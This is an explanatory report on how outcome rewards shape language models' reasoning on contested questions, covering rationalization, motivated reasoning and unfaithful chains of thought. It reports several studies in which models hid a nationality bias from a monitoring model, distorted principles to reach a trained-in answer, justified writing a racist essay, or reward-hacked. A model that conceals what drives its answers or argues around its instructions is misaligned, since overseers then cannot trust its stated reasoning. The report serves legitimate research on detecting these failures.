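# Rewarding a model's conclusions on contested questions: deliberation, rationalization and the design of graders

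## Contested questions and rewards for reaching an answer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to turn large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into reasoning models, which write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Much of this training uses an *outcome reward*, a score that depends only on the final answer and not on the reasoning before it.

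Outcome rewards have worked well in mathematics and programming, where a rule can check the result. But people also ask language models *contested questions*, such as whether a country should legalise assisted dying or whether humans have free will. Informed people disagree about these questions, and no accepted method settles them. To score the answers, a developer needs a *grader*, which is the rule, person or model that assigns the score. The grader compares each answer with an *answer key*, which is the conclusion it treats as right, whether or not it is true. Nobody can show that the key to a contested question is true, as they can in arithmetic, and a model rewarded for reaching the key's conclusion may simply learn to produce arguments that end there.

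### The training loop

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the loop in detail. Each training step takes 32 questions, and the model makes 16 attempts at each. A template tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A program then scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with a stored one for mathematics problems, or by running the code against prepared test cases for programming problems. A second score, with equal weight, rewards following the template. DeepSeek did not score the content of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in the paper, it also skipped the usual stage of imitating worked examples, because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model.

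The loop compares attempts at the same question with one another. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, the *advantage* of that attempt is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

or, in words, how many standard deviations the attempt stands above or below the average of its group. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and score 1, while the other 12 score 0 (leaving the layout score aside). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that the text of the four becomes more probable and the text of the twelve less so. The adjustment covers the whole text, chain of thought included, although only the final answer decided the score. If all sixteen attempts earn the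 same score, none stands out and the question teaches nothing.

This was enough to raise DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. The model's chains of thought also grew much longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches.

For requests with no checkable answer, DeepSeek trained a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a judge would like a response. It used 66,000 pairs of responses, with an earlier DeepSeek model as the judge. When scoring helpfulness, the reward model read only the final summary and ignored the chain of thought, so DeepSeek graded only the end product on these requests, as it had in mathematics. (A separate safety model did read the reasoning.) DeepSeek used these preference scores only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in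 its second round of reinforcement learning. Its researchers found that with more steps, the model being trained could start *reward hacking*, which means raising its score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure.

### Why scoring only the answer works in mathematics

A reward can be imperfect as long as it is reliable enough for a higher score to mean better work on the real task, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Rewards in mathematics come close to perfect because software can extract a final answer and compare it with the true value. The main difficulty is that a correct answer may be in an unexpected format, so developers simplify both expressions before comparing them.

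It is less obvious why a reward for answers should improve the reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, offer a short proof. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the probability that unsound reasoning does, by luck or by errors that cancel. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the scores. With a large enough group of attempts, the expected advantages are

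$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{unsound: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

As long as $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the expected advantage is positive for sound attempts and negative for unsound ones, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the reasoning isn't graded. For example, if a model reasons soundly in 30% of its attempts, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a sound attempt has an expected advantage of about +1.0 and an unsound one about −0.43. Wen and colleagues also tested for the effect in a 32-billion-parameter model, using a second model to judge whether each chain of thought was correct and checking some of the verdicts by hand. The trained version was more likely than the untrained one to produce a right answer with correct reasoning, whether it had one attempt or 1,024.

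The proof has limits even in mathematics. A positive $\beta$ means that some bad reasoning earns full reward, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs. Proofs also have no final answer to match. Shao and colleagues therefore used a *process reward*, a score that depends on the quality of the reasoning or argument. Graders often assign such a score from a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that they check one by one. Shao and colleagues trained a model to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1 by the standards that mathematicians had applied to a sample of proofs.

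The original problem then recurred in the marking model, which could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right mark while inventing the flaws it reported. Fixing this required another model, trained to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the mark.

All of this depends on $\alpha$ exceeding $\beta$. Wen and colleagues assume that it does, on the grounds that a language model learns strong logical habits in pretraining. The assumption is plausible for mathematics, where valid steps from true premises lead to true answers and the answer key is correct. On a contested question, $\alpha$ becomes the probability that careful reasoning reaches the conclusion in the answer key. When careful people reach conclusions on both sides, there is no general reason to expect $\alpha$ to be higher than $\beta$, the same probability for careless reasoning.

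### What could serve as an answer key

How bad the problem is depends on the question, because contested questions differ in what a grader could hold an answer against.

Some disputes will be settled by later events, such as whether the governing party will win the next general election, about which informed people may disagree today. If grading can be delayed until then, answers can be checked against the actual result, although a single result is weak evidence of whether a forecast of 60% was a good one.

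Other factual disputes have no date on which the answer will become known. Executions either lower the murder rate in a given place or they do not, but nobody can run the decisive experiment, and people who have read the same studies still disagree. A grader could reasonably use the majority view among criminologists as its answer key, but that view could be wrong.

People who agree on the facts may still disagree because their values differ. Two people may accept the same figures on assisted dying, including how many patients later regret asking for it, and still disagree because one gives most weight to a patient's control over her own death and the other to protecting people who feel they are a burden. A grader could use a survey majority or a court ruling as the answer key, but either one only records what some people decided, and disagreeing with it does not show that a person has made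 a mistake.

Some philosophical questions are another kind of contested question. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define conceptual questions as those with no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for finding one, on which people can still make progress by debating arguments. One of their examples is whether humans have free will. They exclude the Riemann hypothesis, although it is hard and was then still unproved, because mathematicians agree on what would settle it. The only available answer keys for free will are the opinions of particular philosophers or of the developer, which is why Cooper and colleagues propose rating arguments instead of conclusions.

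Ratings are also difficult to use because raters disagree. In the dataset of Cooper and colleagues, four experts rated the strength of the same critique of approval voting, a system in which voters may back any number of candidates. Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.55, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.94. Some of that spread comes from how they used the scale. The expert who gave 0.94 for strength gave only 0.34 for centrality, which measures how much the attacked point matters to the position, and the four overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore advise multiplying strength by centrality before comparing raters. Some disagreement remains after that, and a developer has to decide whether to use one trusted rater's number, the average, or the whole spread as the answer key.

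Finally, someone with authority over the model can set a position. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document on how it wants Claude to behave. On political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information by default and not to volunteer opinions. Anthropic treats the document as the final authority and wants all other training to be consistent with it, so a grader can use it as a key. This key mostly concerns conduct, and Anthropic describes the underlying ethical questions as unresolved. Its typical failure is *fence-sitting*, in which a model earns its reward by hedging or listing both sides without helping the reader. For a few actions, such as giving serious help with a biological weapon, Anthropic also fixes the conclusion, which is that Claude should refuse even when it cannot immediately counter an argument for helping.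 A government could fix a conclusion in the same way, for instance by requiring every model to describe a disputed border as settled. Such a key is easy to apply, but it is evidence only of what the authority wants.

Real questions mix these kinds. "Should the city cap rents?" contains a factual dispute about how many flats landlords would withdraw, a conflict between present and future tenants, and perhaps a conceptual question about what makes a rent fair. A developer can sometimes split off a part that has an answer key. Cooper and colleagues observe the same of voting rules, where logic can show whether a set of requirements is consistent but not which requirements a good rule should meet.

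A developer can also replace a contested question with a checkable one about people's opinions. "What should be done about rents?" has no checkable answer, but the developer can ask the model what a particular voter thinks should be done, then check the answer by asking her. The developer can reward the model for predicting her reply, or the share of the city that agrees with her, without anyone deciding whether she is right. This replacement is harmless so long as the grader scores the model's answer as a prediction. If the developer uses the survey result to score advice on what the city ought to do, the model is rewarded for recommending whatever is popular.

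### Deliberation, rationalization and motivated reasoning

People suspected that reasons may follow a conclusion instead of leading to it long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from psychology. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where the person wants to reach a particular one. Kunda argued that directional goals work through ordinary thinking, by affecting which memories and rules come to mind and how the person evaluates them. For example, someone who hopes to do well at university recalls past successes more readily than failures, builds a theory of why her temperament suits academic work, and feels that the evidence has convinced her.

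In Kunda's account, people try to construct a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they can find the evidence for it. They give up that conclusion when the arguments against it are strong enough. But they don't notice that they have consulted only part of what they know, and that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a borrowed term.

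Critics in the 1970s had already objected that such findings could be explained without a motive. A person may reach a flattering conclusion because it fits what she already believed, not because she wants it to be true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) still lists how to tell motivated bias from other causes as one of the field's three open questions. Another is what triggers motivated reasoning. Many psychologists point to a threat to a person's identity, which would make the idea hard to apply to software, but the paper also cites studies that found a similar bias in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self.

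Haidt (2001) made a stronger claim about moral judgment in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. He argued that a quick intuition produces the judgment and that reasoning comes afterwards, when somebody asks for a justification. On this view, the reasoner is more like a lawyer building a case than a judge looking for the truth. His best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with two forms of contraception and no ill effects. Most people condemned the pair at once and then searched for reasons. They brought up inbreeding until they remembered the contraception, then emotional harm until they remembered that the story ruled it out. Many ended by saying that they just knew it was wrong.

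Haidt also reinterpreted an older finding. People who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and earlier researchers had inferred that the belief leads to the judgment. Haidt replied that the judgment could just as well lead to the belief, and a correlation doesn't show which came first. Any chain of thought that ends in a moral verdict is ambiguous in the same way, because the verdict may have come first. Haidt presented his model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, and drew much of the evidence from outside moral psychology. He also allowed that reasoning sometimes does produce the judgment, though he thought such cases were rare.

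Four terms help apply these ideas to language models. *Deliberation* is reasoning that would have reached a different conclusion if the considerations had supported it. *Rationalization* is reasoning produced to support a conclusion that something else has already determined, as in Haidt's lawyer. *Motivated reasoning* weighs considerations unevenly because of a preference for one conclusion, whether or not the reasoning also produces the answer. In a model, a tendency left over from training counts as a preference, even if it is nothing like a wish. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer.

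A clear chain of thought is not necessarily a faithful one. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, point out that a chain of thought can be easy for an outsider to check but have no influence on the answer, or can drive the answer while omitting key steps. Outcome rewards do not reliably make the written reasoning influence the answer. In their experiments, small models became more accurate without always coming to depend on what they wrote.

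Motivated reasoning and rationalization are harder to distinguish. Suppose a shopkeepers' association hires an adviser to report on whether the town should close its high street to cars, and she knows the association wants the answer to be no. If she writes down "no" first and then looks for reasons, she is rationalizing, and a memo that presents those reasons as the source of her verdict is unfaithful.

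Suppose instead that she starts undecided and reads twelve studies of similar towns. Seven found that trade rose after the closure and five found that it fell. She goes through the seven unwelcome studies carefully and sets four aside because their samples were too small. She accepts the five welcome ones as they stand, although three have the same defect. Her count is five to three against closure, and she advises against it. If she had applied the same test to every study, the count would have been three to two in favour.

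The adviser's reasoning did produce her verdict, since she had none before she counted and would have advised the other way if all seven unwelcome studies had used large samples. By the definition above, she was deliberating. Her reasoning was also motivated, because she held the evidence on one side to a stricter standard. Her memo can still be faithful, listing each study she set aside and her true reason for doing so. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) apply Kunda's idea to language models and make the same point about chains of thought, that a perfectly faithful record can still mislead whoever monitors it if the reasoning it records is motivated. A reader who checked every statement in the adviser's memo would find nothing false, and would have to open the five studies she never examined to detect the slant.

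## What a reward for the conclusion alone reinforces

The adviser slanted her count because she knew what the shopkeepers wanted. A language model has no such client when training starts, but an outcome reward can teach it to slant its arguments in the same way, or to disregard them. Both effects follow from the mathematics of a training step.

### How the reward reaches the reasoning

Let $x$ be the question, $z$ the chain of thought and $a$ the final answer. A model with parameters $\theta$ writes $z$ with probability $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, then gives $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$. If the grader pays $R(a)$ for an answer, the average reward is

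$$J(\theta) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\, R(a)$$

Training moves $\theta$ along the gradient of $J$, the direction in which the average reward rises fastest. The product rule gives one piece for each of the two probabilities. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, both pieces are averages over the model's own attempts:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\big]$$

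Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the gradient this way in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The first term, the *reasoning term*, raises the probability of chains of thought that led to the rewarded answer. The second, the *answer term*, raises the probability of that answer given the chain of thought that preceded it, whatever that chain of thought said. The same reward $R(a)$ multiplies both terms, and it contains no information about whether the chain of thought $z$ supports the answer $a$.

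Suppose a model, asked whether the city should cap rents, argues for the cap in half its attempts and against it in the other half. It answers yes 80% of the time after arguing for the cap and 30% of the time after arguing against it, so it says yes in 55% of attempts overall. The grader pays 1 for yes and 0 for no. Let a separate adjustable number, a *logit* (the logarithm of the odds), control each of the three probabilities. A small change in a logit changes its probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which gives these gradients:

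| What the logit controls | Calculation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for the cap | 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) | 0.125 |
| Saying yes after arguing for it | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Saying yes after arguing against it | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.105 |

If training adds each gradient to its logit once, the model argues for the cap in 53% of attempts instead of 50%, and it answers yes in 58% of attempts overall instead of 55%. Subtracting the group average, as DeepSeek did, leaves the expected gradients unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.5 here) roughly doubles all three gradients.

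The 0.125 comes from the reasoning term, which reinforces arguments according to the conclusions they reach. A model could acquire motivated reasoning this way. The 0.105 comes from the answer term, which trains the model to endorse the cap even after arguing against it. The calculation doesn't include the merits of rent control. If the grader had rewarded "no" instead, all three gradients would have the same size and the opposite sign.

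Some training methods have a much stronger answer term. They place the key's answer after every chain of thought and make it more likely, at full weight. Zhou and colleagues describe a model that concludes there are 7 apples when the key's answer is 6. Full weight pushes the model to answer 6 after reasoning that leads to 7, and they suspect that this promotes poor reasoning. Their method scales the push by the probability that the model would give the key's answer after that reasoning. In the rent example, full weight would raise the gradient of 0.105 to 0.35, making it the largest of the three.

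The reasoning term depends on the gap between 0.8 and 0.3, just as the proof by Wen and colleagues depends on the gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their algebra applies to any two types of reasoning, and the type that reaches the rewarded answer more often becomes more common. Wen and colleagues replace "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short" to explain why chains of thought grow during training. On a contested question, the two types could be reasoning for a position and reasoning against it.

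### Two habits over many questions

On a single question, learning the right answer looks the same as learning a slant. The difference appears over many questions. Compare a model that follows the evidence with one that advocates yes. Following the evidence produces yes on half the questions and the true answer on 80% of them. Advocating yes produces yes on 90% of the questions and the true answer on half. Their average rewards depend on the answer key:

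| Answer key | Follow the evidence | Advocate yes |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Always the truth | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| The truth, reversed at random on 30% of questions | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| Yes on a fifth of questions, the truth on the rest | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The reward therefore trains the advocate if the key is fixed and the evidence-follower if the key tracks the truth. Random mistakes in the key narrow the evidence-follower's lead but do not reverse it, as long as the key is right more than half the time. Mistakes that all favor the same answer are more dangerous. In this example, the advocate overtakes the evidence-follower once the key marks "yes" as correct regardless of the truth on more than about 43% of questions.

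These results assume that the true answer is yes for half the questions. If the true answer is yes for more than 87.5% of the questions, advocacy earns more even with a perfect answer key. A developer can avoid this by balancing the questions.

They also assume that the model applies one habit everywhere. Suppose the key is slanted on a fifth of the questions and the model can recognize them, perhaps because they are all about politics. It can then advocate on those and follow the evidence on the rest, earning an average reward of 0.82, which is more than either habit would earn alone. The developer could then learn little about the model's behavior on political questions from good results on the others.

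Both habits must also occur in the model's attempts, since training can only reinforce behavior that the model samples. The comparison also needs a true answer for the answer key to track, and a dispute about values may not have one. For factual disputes that events later settle, the developer can ask for a probability instead of a yes or no and grade it with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest estimate has the highest expected score.

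### Reasoning that the answer does not need

The average reward depends only on how often the model gives the rewarded answer, counted across all possible chains of thought. A model that answers yes to the rent cap 55% of the time, regardless of what it has argued, gets the same average reward as the model in the example. Sullivan and Koller (2026) draw a general conclusion from this in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the kind used for mathematics). They prove that an outcome reward allows written reasoning to drift without limit from ordinary human language while the reward never falls. Training by imitation limits this drift because the examples include the reasoning.

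The theorem only covers what can happen. In the experiments, drift appeared mainly on new tasks, where the model could not simply sharpen reasoning it already had. Language models can already argue both sides of rent control, so if the pattern holds there, a slanted reward would be more likely to produce fluent advocacy than gibberish.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives a formal account of *spurious reasoning*, in which a flawed or irrelevant chain of thought precedes a correct answer. Xu writes the reward the developer really wants as a sum:

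$$R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{train}} + R_{\text{missing}}$$

Here $R_{\text{train}}$ pays for the answer, and $R_{\text{missing}}$ would pay for valid reasoning that actually produces it. Take a model that already earns the most it can under $R_{\text{train}}$. Xu's proposition needs three conditions:

- At some point in the text, there is a possible next step that is also optimal under $R_{\text{train}}$.
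- That step would earn more of $R_{\text{missing}}$ than the model's usual behaviour from there.
- The model has some chance of reaching that point.

The model then scores strictly lower under $R_{\text{true}}$ than it could. Taking the better step would gain some of the missing reward without lowering the training reward, but the training reward does not favor that step. A model can therefore guess or recall an answer and write a plausible justification for it without losing any training reward. Xu calls such a model a "clever slacker".

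The proposition does not determine which of the tied models training will produce. Xu also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break a tie, sometimes with an abrupt change in behaviour. One common tie-breaker is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the rent example, many models always answer yes. The one closest to the starting model argues for the cap in 73% of attempts (0.40 ÷ 0.55) and against it in 27%, then answers yes either way. The penalty keeps much of the original mix of arguments, but the answer no longer depends on them.

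On a contested question, adding a small bonus for good reasoning as a tie-breaker doesn't protect honest arguments for the unrewarded answer. If a grader gives 1 for concluding yes and a bonus of 0.1 for good reasoning, an honest argument for yes earns 1.1 and a fabricated one earns 1, so the bonus favours the honest one. But an honest argument for no earns only 0.1, far less than the fabricated argument for yes.

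Some reasoning may also persist after the model has stopped using it. This is called *vestigial reasoning*, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. Early in training, a phrase appears in attempts that happen to earn reward, and training makes the whole text of those attempts more likely. Later the model learns to find the answer without writing anything down. The gap between 0.8 and 0.3 has then closed, so the reasoning term is zero on average. Training no longer encourages the phrase, but it doesn't remove it either, unless the developer also penalizes length. The next section describes a loan-approval experiment that tests this idea.

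Other evidence is mixed. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, a 2025 paper, found that models trained by reinforcement learning for programming, mathematics and logic kept their performance when their written reasoning was removed. The written reasoning seems to have helped the models learn and then become less necessary.

In *VERS* (2026), by contrast, reasoning after a model had settled on an answer still improved accuracy, particularly on questions where that answer was wrong. Researchers let the model think until it had given the same provisional answer four times in a row, typically after about 540 tokens (word fragments). Returning that answer at once lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points compared with letting the model continue. Ending the thinking there but letting the model write out a final answer lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points. Even text that people cannot read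 may be useful to a model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from chains of thought considerably reduced performance.

### Reasoning written backward from the answer

Some methods go further and show the model the answer before it reasons. An early example is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The model attempts each question, and the developers train it on the chains of thought that reached the right answer. Dropping the failed attempts approximates the gradient above, where a reward of 0 also removes them from the average.

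The model learns nothing in this loop from questions it always gets wrong. Zelikman and colleagues therefore put the correct answer to these questions in the prompt and asked the model for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the answer from the prompt and trained the model on the reasoning as if it had been produced unaided. They called this step "rationalization", and it is also rationalization in the sense used in this report.

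The step raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, from 68.8% to 72.5%. In arithmetic, it let the model learn sums of several lengths at once, and accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

Training with hints also produced some odd arguments. In one question, Billy has bought coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the model has to say where he might be. The answer key gave a train station. A model that had seen hints during training wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, and concluded that the answer was the train station. As in the apples problem, the answer didn't follow from the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues also warn that the method amplifies any bias that helps on the dataset, and that rationalization makes this worse by eliciting biased answers the model might not have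 reached on its own.

In *RAVR*, a recent extension of this approach, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a model to reason backward from a known answer. They observe that explaining a known answer is often easier than finding it. They gave a small model the answers to 50 hard questions, each of which it had failed in all eight attempts. For 28 of them, it then produced reasoning that a GPT-5 judge accepted as coherent and free of any sign that the model had seen the answer.

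Their method defines the utility of a chain of thought, $s(z)$, as the probability that the model gives the reference answer after it. If $\mu$ is the average utility without the answer in view, Bayes' rule gives

$$\pi(z \mid x, a^*) = \frac{s(z)}{\mu}\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

where $a^*$ is the reference answer. Seeing the answer makes chains of thought with above-average utility more common, and the average utility rises from $\mu$ to $\mu + \text{Var}(s)/\mu$. Lin and colleagues train the model to reason well with the answer in view, and at the same time pull its ordinary reasoning towards the result. Their prompt asks for a monologue that reads like a "genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery" and forbids any hint of prior access to the answer.

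After training on a general reasoning dataset, the model scored 40.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 35.0% for the same model trained with an ordinary outcome reward. Its chains of thought used "wait" slightly less and "therefore" about three times as often. Lin and colleagues interpret these differences in wording as less hesitation and firmer conclusions.

The proof holds for any reference answer, true or not. In the rent example with "yes" as the reference, $\mu$ is 0.55 and arguments for the cap go from 50% to 73% of the total. With "no" as the reference, $\mu$ is 0.45 and arguments against the cap rise to 78%. "Utility" here means only that an argument makes the model more likely to agree with the reference answer. Stating an inference more firmly is welcome in a physics problem with a known answer, but on rent control it may just make the model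 sound surer than the considerations warrant. Lin and colleagues tested questions with well-defined answers, though they think extending the work to more open-ended tasks is promising.

### What removes bad arguments

These methods can work in mathematics because a bad derivation usually gives a wrong answer. Zelikman and colleagues found that a mistake in the written steps of an addition was very likely to make the sum wrong, so checking the sum also checked most of the steps. This check is weaker when there are few possible answers. Guessing is right about 20% of the time on a five-option question and 50% of the time on a two-option question, and simple word associations can raise the five-option rate to about 30%. Zelikman and colleagues say such settings yield many poor rationales, and leave open the problem of filtering them.

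Even in mathematics, flawed reasoning can reach the right answer, and a reward for the answer alone reinforces it. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to inspect attempts that had reached the right answer, and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of them. When Ding and colleagues trained one model with an outcome reward, its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning stayed at around 30%. Wen and colleagues saw steadier improvement in a different model, although a substantial share of its correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning late in training. Both estimates depend on automated judges, which can be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many such judges objected to trivialities such as unsimplified fractions.

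Ding and colleagues got better results on competition problems when they scored flawed attempts as failures, though progress was slower at first. If flaws go unpenalized, accuracy can rise while the reasoning becomes less reliable. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports this for an outcome reward that raised accuracy on problems combining text and images from 51% to 54%.

A fixed key to a contested question weakens this filter and can even reverse it. Suppose a model follows the evidence in half of its attempts and reaches yes in 50% of them, while in the other half it argues for yes and reaches it 90% of the time. If the key's answer is yes, Wen and colleagues' formula gives the careful attempts an expected advantage of −0.44 and the others +0.44, so training removes the careful reasoning.

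To restore the filter, a grader needs a test that bad arguments fail more often than good ones. A grader can detect some errors even when the conclusion is in dispute. In an argument about rent control, for example, the grader can mark down a misreported study, a contradiction or an inference that does not follow. These checks would not catch a slant like the adviser's.

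## What models learned when trained toward fixed conclusions

The calculations above predict that a model may slant its arguments toward the rewarded answer, or give that answer regardless of what it has argued. Researchers have looked for both habits in trained models, but mostly using loan applications, gambles, harmful requests and coding style rather than contested questions. These tasks resemble contested questions because the reward fixes a conclusion regardless of the merits of the case. Only two of the main studies below used political questions. One trained models to please users with strong political views but did not examine any chains of thought. The other compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with its answers but did no training.

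### Loan decisions that followed nationality

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study published online, trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to act as a loan officer. Each prompt described an invented applicant for a $5,000 loan, including their age, sex, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to assess whether the applicant would repay, write out its reasoning, and recommend approval or rejection. The answer key approved every Canadian and rejected every American, regardless of whether they were likely to repay. The model earned 2 points for matching the key, up to half a point each for a correct layout and a valid answer, and nothing for the content of its reasoning.

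The model learned the key within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applicants, its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, almost the same share as before training, usually in an opening summary of the application.

Two loan applications that differed only in nationality show how the bias entered the model's argument. Both applicants were 65-year-old men who earned $63,265 a year, spent $64,355 and requested a loan of about 8% of their income. For the Canadian, the model called the shortfall a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income. For the American, it wrote that the shortfall could indicate financial strain and that the loan was a significant portion of his income. It also pointed out that he might soon retire.

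The researchers then tested whether this reasoning affected the recommendation. They took 1,200 responses whose reasoning did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt, kept the old reasoning and had the model make a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all would have flipped if the model had been taking its answer straight from the prompt. Nationality therefore affected the recommendation by slanting the reasoning that led to it.

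Like the model, the shopkeepers' adviser reached her verdict through a slanted argument. But she would have reversed her advice if the unwelcome studies had been better, whereas an applicant's finances hardly affected the model's recommendation. Nationality had fixed the model's conclusion, so the model was rationalizing, even though its answer depended on its written argument. A test that checks only whether a model relies on its reasoning would not detect this.

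A commenter on the study objected that the 85% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. On this view, the model's recommendation is fixed once it reads the nationality, and the reasoning merely stores it. A few hundred words of one-sided argument are easier to pick up on than a single word in the prompt. The two never conflicted during training, so training didn't teach the model to ignore the argument. The commenter expected the model to rely less on the argument with longer or more varied training, because a model that uses only the nationality can't be misled by a badly worded argument.

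One of the researchers agreed with much of this and tried giving the model more room to write after the nationality changed:

| Reasoning kept from the original response | Recommendations that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| All of it, with no chance to add more | about 85% |
| All of it, with the option to continue | 75% |
| The first half, with the rest written anew | about 37% |

In one case, the model added that the applicant's income was relatively high, then approved a loan it had originally rejected. So nationality kept influencing the text as the model wrote. That fits both accounts, and only a longer training run could show whether the model's reliance on its own argument fades. The reward gives no reason to expect that reliance to last, since a model that ignores its argument gets the same reward.

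The researchers also tried keys based on other attributes, such as age, occupation and education. Before training, they measured how the model's citing the attribute as a reason correlated with its matching the key. Training tended to make the model cite the attribute more often when the correlation was positive and less often when it was negative. The reasoning term predicts this pattern, although the changes were small.

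One key approved only applicants who spent more than they earned. The model learned to describe a surplus of $90 as too thin to support new debt and a deficit of $940 as insignificant. A second model, which checked the responses one at a time, correctly recorded that the reasoning used net income. It could not detect that the standard had changed between applicants, because that requires comparing two responses.

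The study used a single small model, and its earlier training as a polite assistant may have discouraged it from citing nationality. Whether someone will repay a loan also isn't a contested question, since a bank can wait and find out. Still, the experiment shows that an outcome reward can produce slanted arguments even when no one rewards the slant or penalizes honesty about it.

### Arguing around a contrary instruction

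The loan officer's instructions did not mention nationality. Howe and Carroll set up a more direct conflict by training models to prefer one option and then instructing them to prefer the other.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and two sets of everyday choices. One set was between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble, and the other was between a reward now and a larger one later. Four models each learned to favor one of these options. A clear recommendation of the favored option scored 1 and anything else scored 0, with a small penalty for bad layout. A fifth model learned to comply with harmful requests. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and training used only the best and the worst. Each set contained about 300 examples, with around 60 kept for testing.

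Of the experiments here that examined reasoning, this one comes closest to contested questions, because how much risk to accept is partly a matter of values, and the gamble had a higher expected value than the alternative in some examples and a lower one in others. But these were small private decisions that involved none of the conflicting evidence or competing interests of a dispute about rent control.

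After training the models, Howe and Carroll added a "constitution" to the prompt, a list of principles that favored the opposite option to the one training had rewarded. The longer a model had trained, the less often it followed the principles and the more its reasoning distorted them. One model, told to choose the greatest long-term benefit, took the immediate reward, arguing that it might not need the later one in a year. The model trained on harmful requests argued that a racist essay would help combat racism by making people angry and so raising awareness.

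As in the rent example, models trained in either direction, toward caution or toward risk, argued their way around principles that favored the other.

Part of the effect may come from the prompt. For the everyday choices, the prompt had the model state which response seemed correct before working through the principles, which encourages it to justify an answer it has already given. Howe and Carroll therefore also tried a prompt without that step. With that prompt, the models followed the principles more often on average, but in most settings they still followed them less often as training continued.

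Howe and Carroll measured motivated reasoning by using a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as a judge. It read the principles, the user's question and the reasoning, then gave a score from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the two researchers independently scored 50 examples, matching the judge's score exactly in 27 and coming within one point in 46. When they grouped the scores into low (1 and 2) and high (3 to 5), Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.80.

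The agreement is good, but the 50 examples all came from one stage of one training run, and the human rater was one of the researchers. The judge could also usually tell from the reasoning whether the model was about to break the principles, so some of the rise in the judge's scores may reflect the broken principles rather than the quality of the argument.

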